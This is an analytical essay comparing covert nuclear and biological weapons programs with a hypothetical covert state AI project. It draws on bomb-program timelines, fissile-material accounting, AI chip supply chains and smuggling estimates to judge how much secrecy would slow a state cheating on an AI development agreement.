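# Covert weapons programs and covert AI development: where the comparison breaks down

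## What the secrecy penalty is and what the weapons record says

A covert weapons program is one that a state hides from other states or from inspectors, because a treaty prohibits it or because rivals would try to stop it. Iraq, Libya and South Africa each ran one for nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union ran a very large one for biological weapons after signing the treaty that bans them. Researchers now use this history to guess how much slower a secret AI project would be than an open one if a state joined an agreement to limit advanced AI and then carried on in secret. No state has done this yet, and it is an open question whether weapons programs are any guide.

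Several such agreements have been proposed. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under the group's scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists hidden projects backed by member states among the reasons it might fail. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways to check compliance, with a separate group for covert projects. Leaders in such an agreement would have to choose between risking that a hidden project reaches superintelligence first and abandoning the deal to race themselves. Keeping the deal is an easy choice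 if hiding slows the cheater by ten years, but a hard one if it does so by only six months. The AI Futures Project has modeled how a covert project might fare, and in *Additional research for Plan A* it calls the result a best guess about which team members had different intuitions.

### Delay, lag and ceiling

The secrecy penalty is the extra time or money a program needs, or the scale it gives up, because it must stay hidden. It should be measured by comparing a hidden project with the same project, in the same state and with the same staff, if it had no need to hide its existence. Nobody can observe both, so every figure for the penalty is an inference. It also matters whether a figure measures time, money or scale.

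Delay is the extra time secrecy adds to reaching a fixed goal. If a state could build its first bomb in six years openly and needs nine in secret, the delay is three years. Lag is the distance behind competitors who work in the open and keep advancing. A hidden project can meet every milestone on its own schedule and still fall further behind if the open projects speed up. The ceiling is the largest scale a project can reach without being detected. A state might be able to hide a thousand AI chips at almost no extra cost but be unable to hide a million, however much it spends. If the goal requires a million chips, the delay can't be measured because the project never reaches the goal. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses this kind of measure when it treats the number of chips that nobody can trace to an owner as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

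These measures can give very different numbers for the same project. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through an economic model of a pause between two rival powers, with illustrative figures that are not estimates of any real country. The follower starts six months behind the leader, meaning that it can do what the leader could do six months earlier. If the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to draw level, twice its lag. Those two figures fit together only if the follower gets most of its progress (81 percent at the start) from ideas that spread from the leader, a supply that dries up as the gap closes. In the simple version of the model, the catch-up time is

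T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the capability gap when the leader stops, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that borrowed ideas close each month. Catch-up time also changes with the date. Gan lets both countries' stock of chips keep growing during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating after a year needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. The gap in capability is the same in all three cases.

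The risk of discovery is separate from the secrecy penalty, though the two are easily confused. A project could be discovered in its first week without having been slowed at all, or progress slowly for twenty years without being noticed. Gan models discovery separately, using the number of findings inspectors make per month, m, and the number of months in which a finding is still useful, w. The chance that they catch a cheater in time is then 1 − e^(−mw). In the example, deterrence requires at least about 0.032 findings a month, which gives a 32 percent chance with a twelve-month window.

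The cheater in this model runs its usual program at its usual speed, so its secrecy penalty is zero. If hiding doubled the time it needed, to 24 months, the same formula implies that the same inspectors would catch it a little more than half the time. The penalty gives inspectors more time but doesn't make them better at detection. A state can also lower its risk of discovery by buying fewer chips, hiring fewer people and building more slowly. The pace of any covert program therefore partly reflects how much risk its leaders were willing to take.

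### What each kind of program needs

A nuclear weapons program needs fissile material, a design that turns the material into an explosion, and a way to know that the design works. Fissile material comes from enriching uranium, usually in centrifuges, or from reprocessing spent reactor fuel to extract plutonium. The political scientist Jacques Hymans writes in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* that specialists generally regard producing this material as the hardest step. Apart from the United States, which finished both routes at almost the same time, six countries made their first bomb with plutonium and three with uranium. The choice of material affects the rest of the work. The United States dropped a simple gun-type uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever testing the design, but it tested the more complicated plutonium device before using one on Nagasaki.

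A biological weapons program needs a strain of a dangerous microbe, equipment to grow it in quantity, processing that keeps the product potent in storage, and a means of delivery. Because microbes multiply, a small sample of the right strain can seed a whole production run, whereas a nuclear weapons program has to accumulate its plutonium or enriched uranium. Processing and delivery tend to be harder, because living material is fragile and handling it well takes practice.

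An AI project needs compute, algorithms, data and people. Compute means the chips that train and run the system, plus the buildings and electricity they need. Algorithms are the methods by which a system learns, and data is what it learns from. People design the experiments and maintain the machinery, though AI systems now do a growing part of this work. Compute requires physical equipment that must be shipped and powered, while algorithms and most data can be sent over a network. A hidden project would also divide its compute differently from a commercial one. In Gan's example, a lab at full speed puts half its compute into making models more capable and 5 percent into safety research, which leaves 45 percent for serving customers. A covert project has no customers, so it can use those chips for research, but it forgoes the revenue that would have paid for them.

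### Bomb projects before and after 1970

The timing figures that people usually take from weapons history come from Hymans, who compared every nuclear project that followed a firm political decision to build a bomb. He counted seventeen and timed each from that decision to the first successful test, the fielding of a working weapon without a test, or abandonment. He took most of the classifications from a dataset by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, but removed Argentina, counted Yugoslavia as a real attempt, added Syria, and dated North Korea's success to its 2009 test because the 2006 one had failed.

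| Project began | Outcome | Years to success or abandonment |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | Bomb | United States 3, Soviet Union 4, Britain 6, France 6, China 9, India 10, Israel 15 |
| 1970 or later | Bomb | South Africa 5, Pakistan 18, North Korea 29 |
| 1970 or later | Abandoned | Syria 6, South Korea 8, Iraq 9, Brazil 12, Yugoslavia 13, Libya 33 |
| 1970 or later | Undecided when Hymans wrote | Iran 26 |

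All seven early projects succeeded, in about seven years on average (7.6 using the whole-year figures in the table). Only three of the ten later ones did, in about seventeen (17.3). The later average covers three very different countries. Without North Korea it drops to eleven and a half years, and South Africa was quicker than the typical early project. Hymans calls the data "hardly unimpeachable", since states still conceal much of their nuclear past, and any such list will favor programs that were discovered. He adds that the other available lists show the same basic trend.

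The gap between seven and seventeen years could be read as a ten-year delay caused by secrecy. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and a state that sought the bomb after that usually had something to hide.

In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) accepts that international controls explain part of the slowdown, but he puts most of the blame on management. Export controls and inspections became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, at least twenty years after projects had started to slow down. Money was not the main problem either, since the states that failed were on average richer than the states that succeeded. Building a bomb takes large numbers of scientists and engineers who care about the work and can tell their superiors when something is wrong. The early nuclear states, even Stalin's Soviet Union, mostly let such people run their own work. Many later ones had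 weak institutions and a strongman who could overrule the experts whenever he liked, and often did.

Hymans's main example is Iraq. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the program in the 1980s, set scientists against one another and made them duplicate finished work. In 1987 he asked the head of the centrifuge team, Mahdi Obeidi, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but said one out of fear, and Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush that followed, the costly rotor cracked on its first test run. Kamel also dropped the program's earlier enrichment method in favor of centrifuges, according to *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs 2013), a review of Hymans's book. His reliance on black-market suppliers exposed the work to foreign scrutiny. After ten years and a billion dollars, Iraq had no weapons-grade uranium, even though it had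 managed to hide most of the program. Inspectors were shocked by the facilities they found after the 1991 Gulf War.

China in the 1950s and 1960s was poor, isolated and in political turmoil, yet it tested a bomb nine years after starting, three years ahead of its own target. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans credits the success to the project's head, General Nie Rongzhen, who put expertise above political loyalty, and adds that Mao's hostility to bureaucracy regularly endangered the work.

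The management thesis is persuasive about Iraq, but it does not show that secrecy did little harm to the program. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans considers several rival explanations (technical difficulty, the leaders' resolve, the treaty, alliances, military threats and economic resources), but he does not list secrecy as a separate factor. Some of what he counts as bad management may be an effect of secrecy. For instance, he notes that Iraq came to depend on unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers, and a state that can order openly from reputable firms has less need of them. Slow progress can also lead to secrecy. Hymans observes that when Iran hid weapons-related work, the reason was often that the work had barely begun or was going badly.

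Treating the ten-year gap as a measurement has two further problems. First, the early projects were not open either. The Manhattan Project, the fastest of them all, worked under wartime secrecy. The gap therefore compares two periods that involved different kinds of states and both included hidden programs. Second, the averages leave out every project that failed. If secrecy caused any program to fail outright, that effect appears in the success rate, not in the seventeen-year average. The gap is therefore not even an upper limit on the penalty. The most informative single case may be South Africa, which hid its program and had a bomb in five years. One country is thin evidence, but it shows that secrecy does not automatically add a decade.

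### Who compares AI with nuclear weapons

The comparison is also popular well outside debates about secrecy. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recalls in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, as a precedent for regulating AI when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. Berg and Ho (2025) report in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that a US congressional commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI its top recommendation.

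*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case and sorts them into four problem areas. The first is the early years of a transformative technology, such as the period between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945. The second is security strategy, where the works adapt ideas like deterrence to rivalry between AI powers. The third is international institutions, for which nuclear treaties and the IAEA serve as models. The fourth is domestic safety rules, where the works draw on the regulation of nuclear power.

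The writers Hatz reviews justify comparing AI with nuclear weapons on the grounds that both came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter greatly to national power and could do harm on a global scale. They also concede large differences. AI is mostly software, it moves faster, private companies lead it, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Hatz argues that the analogy is still useful because it supplies concepts, warns of approaches that failed and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Those uses don't require the two technologies to be closely alike, but applying a delay in years from bomb programs to AI does, because it assumes that secrecy slows both kinds of work by the same means and to a similar degree. The literature falls into four areas, and the secrecy penalty is not one of them.

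The sharpest rejection of the comparison in policy debate is AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an essay by Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz. They give three reasons:

- **Breadth of use.** Nuclear technology has one application that dominates its politics, the bomb. AI is useful across the whole economy, and many capable models are free to download.
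- **Inputs that nobody can withhold.** A chain reaction needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce enough to control. AI has no equivalent. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, rivals can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.
- **Gradual strategic effect.** A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes its position in the world. The value of AI rises by degrees with performance.

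Kahn and Horowitz are arguing about how to govern AI, so their points apply somewhat differently to how much secrecy would slow a state down. Klyman and Piliero (2024) make a related argument about breadth in *AI and the A-bomb*. They note that a country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, while no special mode separates a helpful AI system from a harmful one. Röhrlich thinks this makes the nuclear line look clearer than it was. She points out that most proliferation crises centered on disagreement over where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay, and that states had to negotiate it. If she is right, past bomb programs also had civilian cover, and AI offers more of it.

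The objection about inputs is weaker when applied to the secrecy penalty. Even if a leaky export ban fails as a ban, a state that has to smuggle its chips still pays more for them, waits longer and gets fewer, which are the disadvantages the penalty measures. How much they matter depends on how AI develops. In the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) concludes that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that outsiders can monitor. The same conditions would make a covert project expensive.

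The right measure of the secrecy penalty depends on whether a technology's value rises gradually. Delay is the natural measure for a bomb, because the goal is definite and a state that reaches it late still has a bomb. If AI's value rises gradually, a covert project that takes three years to reach today's frontier may have gained little by then, and its lag behind open competitors matters more. A pause complicates this, because it stops the open frontier from moving and gives the covert project a fixed target again. Superintelligence would also complicate it. Kahn and Horowitz accept that it might give its first owner a lasting advantage, though they consider the idea unproven.

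## Materials: fissile material and AI chips

A chokepoint is an input that a program needs and few suppliers can make. Fissile material is the chokepoint for a bomb, and advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to one. Both are expensive and take a long industrial process to make, and inspectors can in principle count them. But chips differ from uranium once a state has them, and some of the differences make concealment much easier.

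### How much uranium a bomb takes

Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent, while bomb designers prefer about 93 percent. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, so practical methods separate them by their slight difference in mass. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more, which pushes the heavier molecules outward, and the gas near the axis passes to the next machine. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant needs hundreds or thousands of them.

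The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, sets out the arithmetic. Each kilogram of product (P) takes this much feed (F):

F/P = (xp − xt) / (xf − xt)

Here xp, xf and xt are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the feed and the waste. With 93 percent product, natural feed and waste at 0.3 percent, each kilogram of product takes 0.927/0.004, or 232 kg, of natural uranium. The work of separating the isotopes is measured in separative work units (SWU), and each kilogram of product takes 202 SWU. Holdren allows 25 kg of this metal for an implosion bomb, which is more complex than a gun-type bomb but needs half as much. One bomb therefore takes 5.8 tonnes of natural uranium and 5,050 SWU. About a hundred modern commercial centrifuges could do this work in a year, though Iran would have needed between 500 and 850 of its newest machines.

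Carlson (2024), in *HALEU*, gives 6.1 tonnes and 5,370 SWU. These figures differ from Holdren's mainly because the two define a bomb's worth of uranium differently. Carlson uses 25 kg of uranium-235, while Holdren uses 25 kg of uranium metal, which contains only about 23 kg of uranium-235. Scaling Holdren's figures up to match gives 6.2 tonnes and 5,430 SWU, within about 2 percent of Carlson's.

Carlson's 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more) is what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make one bomb. For plutonium, which reactors produce from uranium-238, the figure is 8 kg. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, stresses that a significant quantity is neither the minimum for a bomb nor a critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction. The US Department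 of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier proposal to cut the IAEA's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth. Moore points out that halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, and the IAEA is chronically short of money. The threshold therefore depends partly on the IAEA's budget, although there is a physical minimum below it.

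Most of the work of enrichment comes early. By Holdren's figures, enriching natural uranium to 5 percent takes 71 percent of the separative work needed for a bomb. Reaching 60 percent, Iran's level before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, takes 97 percent. A state that enriches its own reactor fuel has therefore already done most of the work of producing bomb-grade uranium. If it has plenty of that fuel, it can reduce the remaining work by leaving more uranium-235 in the waste. Carlson calculates that if the waste keeps 2 percent uranium-235, producing a significant quantity from 5 percent fuel takes only 835 SWU, about a sixth of the work required from natural uranium.

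### Why a covert program needs a second supply

The quickest route to a bomb would be to take this civilian uranium, and material accountancy exists to catch a state that tries. Each site keeps books on its nuclear material, much as a warehouse does. At intervals the operator measures everything on hand, and inspectors check the result against the books. The gap is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

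MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, so its books show 110 kg. If the operator finds only 102 kg, 8 kg is missing, which is one significant quantity.

At sites that hold countable items, such as complete fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Plants that process powders, liquids or gases rarely get zero because no measurement is perfect, and a state can hide theft within the error. At a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1 percent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA also warns of falsified records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another site during an inspection. Inspectors time their visits by how quickly each material could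 become bomb parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

A state that doesn't want to gamble on fooling the inspectors has to make its material outside the books. It needs its own ore, a plant to convert the ore into gas and a plant to enrich it, all in addition to whatever it runs openly. The monitoring project Iran Watch has estimated how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for five bombs at a secret site, once the centrifuges were in place:

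| Starting material | Separative work (SWU) | Days with 3,132 centrifuges | Days with 1,566 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | 561 | 15 | 29 |
| Uranium enriched up to 5% | 5,987 | 153 | 305 |
| Natural uranium | 19,464 | 496 | 992 |

Iran Watch assumes 20 kg of uranium per bomb, so its totals are lower than Holdren's. At the larger site, starting from natural uranium instead of the state's declared stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent adds sixteen months. A plant half that size would be easier to hide but would take twice as long. These times are theoretical minimums and exclude the time needed to build the plants.

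A second supply of fissile material is slow to build, but several states hid one for a while. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the IAEA's original system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. All of these programs came to light or ended before they produced a weapon. After Iraq came close to building one, governments gave inspectors wider powers, and Baker knows of no major failure under the strongest version of the system. Even now, the full accounting rules apply only once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. States that have accepted the stronger rules must also report their mines.

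### Microbes and the limits of counting

None of this works for biological weapons. A culture that doubles every hour grows a thousandfold in ten hours. A scientist could therefore take a drop from a declared freezer and regrow the missing amount before the next inspection, and the opening and closing stocks would still match. Microbes also have no equivalent of the significant quantity. Baker counts only two major agreements outside nuclear arms control since the Second World War that require verification, and the treaty banning biological weapons is not one of them. The two cover chemical weapons and conventional forces in Europe.

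Because pathogens multiply, a covert biological program doesn't need to build a second supply, and once it has the right strain, secrecy adds almost nothing to the cost of its central ingredient. Large purchases can still attract attention, as Iraq's orders of growth media did. Chips fall between fissile material and pathogens. They don't multiply, so a state has to obtain every one, but using them doesn't consume them.

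### Who makes AI chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating. Printing the finest circuits on silicon requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Two or three companies dominate that market, including Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea.

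China is building its own chip supply chain, led by Huawei. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips that year. Because chips vary widely in power, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch puts Huawei's output at 880,000 H100e and Nvidia's at 23 million.

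High-bandwidth memory is Huawei's main bottleneck. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects them to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of that year's 1.5 million chips use Chinese memory. If that were its only source, Huawei could make around 1 million H100-equivalents (H100e) a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch also expects China to have no extreme ultraviolet machines of its own until after 2030. Even so, under optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei could reach 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030.

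Epoch concludes that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia, but China might still be able to supply a covert project. Chinese production of a million H100 equivalents a year would be only 1 percent of Nvidia's output, but it would be enough to build an enormous computer. Inspectors who watched only TSMC and ASML would miss all of this production, so an agreement would also need inspectors inside Chinese chip and memory factories.

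### Withholding chips and watching them

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) supports Kahn and Horowitz's objection in AI Frontiers about inputs that nobody can withhold. It argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, partly because surging demand has made export controls hard to enforce, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as gray markets for China.

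Other writers see chips as the natural thing to control. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), frontier AI requires compute, large clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and suppliers can withhold chips because they are physical objects. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* likens AI training to uranium enrichment because both put a key input through a long, costly process that outsiders might be able to monitor. It adds that several steps in making AI chips have fewer than three suppliers.

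The disagreement is smaller if chip production is considered separately from tracking finished chips. Production looks easier to monitor than uranium enrichment. By Iran Watch's figures, Iran probably built more than 13,000 advanced centrifuges between early 2021 and May 2025, while the IAEA could not monitor their manufacture. China has a much larger industrial base than Iran but still cannot make the machines that print the most advanced chips. To make frontier chips secretly, a state would have to reproduce a supply chain that no single country has.

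Finished AI chips are harder to track than fissile material. Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are relatively rare and emit radiation. Chips emit no radiation and look like other electronics, and the legal trade in them is huge.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the smuggling that followed is the best evidence of how well a buyer can evade controls on compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled compute totaled 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the compute in China, 3 percent of the world's, and roughly what xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time. Smuggling tripled from about 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000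 in 2025.

Epoch estimated the total in two ways. The first starts outside China, with cases publicly alleged in indictments and press investigations. These total about 282,000 H100e, nearly 90% of it from two cases. In the larger one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of equipment to a front company that passed servers on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Comparing imports with the chips on site is a form of material accountancy. Epoch lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000 H100e (180,000 to 1.6 million).

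The other method starts with dealers in China, where reporters have found dozens. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024, 20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each might sell in a year, generally between about 200 and 12,000. It then added an allowance for companies that arrange their own imports, which reporters don't see. The resulting estimate was 700,000 H100e (230,000 to 2.3 million).

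The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch assumes a detection rate between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent (a footnote puts the top of the range at 60). Before any other adjustment, the 282,000 H100e in known cases would imply a total of 2.8 million at a 10 percent detection rate and about 350,000 at 80 percent. Epoch based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Those are reasonable comparisons, but neither crime involves moving large numbers of servers across borders.

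The final interval is probably too narrow, because averaging two wide distributions automatically shrinks the spread and some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence. Two earlier estimates, from the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, fall in the same range. They add less support than independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk's estimate and Epoch's dealer model both built on the Center's work.

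Customs data provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nuclear inspectors make the same comparison for every uranium shipment. Searches of records that name the chips have found far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and Chinese government records and found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million over three years, and 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutes had bought in about six months.

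The resale price of smuggled chips also shows roughly how much evasion costs. In China, it can be one and a half or two times what the manufacturer charges. A buyer who paid that for every chip would get half to two-thirds as many for the same money. That is a real handicap, but a government that badly wanted the chips could afford it.

### Why an agreement would not work like export controls

These figures measure evasion of rules that only one side enforces. Reselling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise and buyers don't have to hide the chips once they arrive. American rules also generally allow Chinese companies to rent computing power in data centers abroad. Under an agreement that every major producer enforced, the buyer's own government would have promised to stop the trade. An open market with a hundred dealers could hardly survive unless that government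 was cheating, in which case it would have to keep the dealers quiet.

A covert project would also have to keep its chips hidden for as long as it ran. A smuggler only has to escape notice until delivery, because an indictment two years later doesn't bring the chips back. Epoch notes that catching a repeat offender tends to expose earlier deals, and under an agreement, evidence of those deals could lead inspectors to a cluster that is still running. Smugglers also depend on a large legal trade, so they would have less to divert if an agreement limited production or sent every new chip to a registered site.

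A government, however, has options that smugglers don't. It can leave chips it already owns off its declaration, without needing to cross a border or use a front company or dealer. It can also divert chips from its own factories, and its intelligence services can help with the cover story. For China or the United States, the most likely source of hidden chips would be domestic, and the smuggling estimates don't include those chips. The 660,000 figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on how many chips a covert project could get.

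### Which way each difference moves the penalty

Because chip production is so concentrated, losing access to suppliers would set back a covert AI project more than a bomb program. A bomb program that lost access to declared uranium could build a second supply in a few years, and Iran's secret plants would have provided one. A covert AI project cut off from TSMC and the foreign memory makers would have to rely on its stockpile or on Chinese chips, which are three to four years behind. The effect is weakest for China and strongest for countries with no chip industry.

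However, the number of chips already in civilian hands makes them harder to control than fissile material, and at the start of an agreement this probably matters more. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that companies had sold more than 15 million H100e by January 2026, and Nvidia alone was on course to add 23 million during the year. Accountancy depends on a good opening inventory, and nobody kept one as those chips were bought and sold. If a first count missed 1 percent of the January total, 150,000 H100e would be unaccounted for from the start. Civilian AI chips can also be used for a prohibited training run immediately, whereas low-enriched uranium needs months of work before it can be used in a bomb.

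Concentrated ownership makes this less alarming than it sounds. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold 71 percent of the world's AI compute, and that 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, compared with about 10 percent in China. Inspectors would know where to find most of it. China's share is also scattered among many developers and prone to defects, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. A government that wanted one large cluster would therefore have to gather chips already in use, and their users might notice the loss.

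AI chips can be reused for many training runs, whereas every additional bomb takes another 25 kg of uranium-235. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). An H100 running at half its rated speed performs about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so a thousand of them would reach the limit in under twelve days and could do so about thirty times a year. A state that hides its chips once can keep using them for as long as they last, which spreads the effort and expense of hiding them over many runs.

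The cheater's main disadvantage is that chips don't last. Highly enriched uranium keeps practically forever, but chips fail, and a covert project cannot send them back to the manufacturer. If 5 percent failed each year without replacement, 77 percent would still work after five years. At 20 percent a year, only a third would. Hidden chips also become a smaller share of the world's computing power as open production continues. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales of computing power grow about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total grew at that rate, a hidden stock equal to 3 percent of it would be below half a percent two years later. A pause in chip production would stop that relative decline, but the chips would still fail. Ageing therefore adds little to the penalty in the first year and a good deal by the fifth.

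A state with half the uranium it needs for a bomb cannot build one, but a state with half the chips it wanted can still train a smaller model or train more slowly. This makes a shortage less harmful to an AI project that needs only modest gains, but more harmful to one that has to match open competitors, because every missing chip leaves it further behind.

Inspectors also have no physical minimum to work from when they look for hidden AI chips. Röhrlich argues that states negotiate the line between safe and dangerous uses. That applies even to the significant quantity of fissile material, but physics limits how far negotiators can move that number. According to the draft treaty, nobody knows what scale of AI training becomes dangerous. Besides limiting training, the treaty bans groups of more than 16 H100e outside monitored sites. At the same half speed, 16 H100s would need about two years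 to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the ban is consistent with the training limit. Neither rule sets a level below which a hidden project is known to be harmless. If better methods let developers do more with each chip, the same hidden stock becomes more useful every year, and the penalty falls even if nobody smuggles more chips.

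## Facilities: what can be seen and what civilian use hides

Outsiders who lose track of a state's centrifuges or chips may still be able to find the building that houses them. To do so, they have to notice the building and recognize what it is for. They fail to notice some facilities, and they see others for years but mistake them for something else.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) reports that by 1962, American analysts had located the main facilities of the Soviet space program but could not distinguish them from missile facilities, because both programs used the same boosters and launch sites. When the United States sought a freeze on missiles in 1964, it asked to inspect both kinds of site. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, Soviet missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centers.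 Analysts could now distinguish the two from overhead, and American negotiators stopped asking for inspections.

Underground nuclear tests raised a similar difficulty. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), seismologists in 1963 could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

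Noticing a possible covert facility and recognizing what it is require different tools. Baker suggests that an efficient search starts with cheap methods that cover a lot of ground but raise many false alarms, then applies expensive, reliable methods to the suspected sites. Laboratories do the same when they screen for a disease by testing pooled samples, then retest the people in any positive pool.

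### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe use two properties to explain why states manage to limit some dual-use technologies (those with both civilian and military uses) and not others. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether they follow separate paths of development, whether states deploy them differently, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, inspectors may learn secrets unrelated to the treaty, so states are less willing to let them in.

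One study classified 24 weapons technologies by how easily military uses can be distinguished from civilian ones and how widely the civilian economy uses the technology. Nuclear technology scores low on both. A plant that enriches reactor fuel can also enrich uranium for a bomb, but nuclear sites stand apart from the rest of the economy, so states can open them to inspectors without exposing much else. Military and civilian uses of biotechnology since 1953 are just as hard to tell apart, but biotechnology is used throughout civilian industry. States banned biological weapons but never agreed on a way to verify the ban.

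AI is not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe discuss it in their conclusion and expect it to have the worst combination of traits for arms control. They think military AI will probably look like civilian AI, with any evidence of its purpose hidden in source code, and that states will not let rivals examine code on which so much else depends. They conclude that efforts to control AI face insurmountable challenges.

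Vaynman and Volpe's forecast concerns limits on military AI. An agreement on frontier AI would ban very large training runs regardless of who ordered them, so inspectors would need to know a run's size but not its purpose. Vaynman and Volpe also excluded anything that can be a component of a weapon but not a weapon itself, such as a microprocessor, so we can learn little from their data about AI chips or the buildings that hold them. Daley applies their framework to training clusters and places them between missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster of thousands of chips is a large industrial installation that needs power and cooling, but permitted research, commercial services and secret government work can all run on it.

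### From Oak Ridge to a school cafeteria

The first enrichment plants were enormous. The wartime gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which pumped uranium gas through fine membranes, covered 44 acres under one roof, employed 12,000 people and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces this comparison from the MIT nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp. Kemp argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly every state could now develop a basic centrifuge without foreign help.

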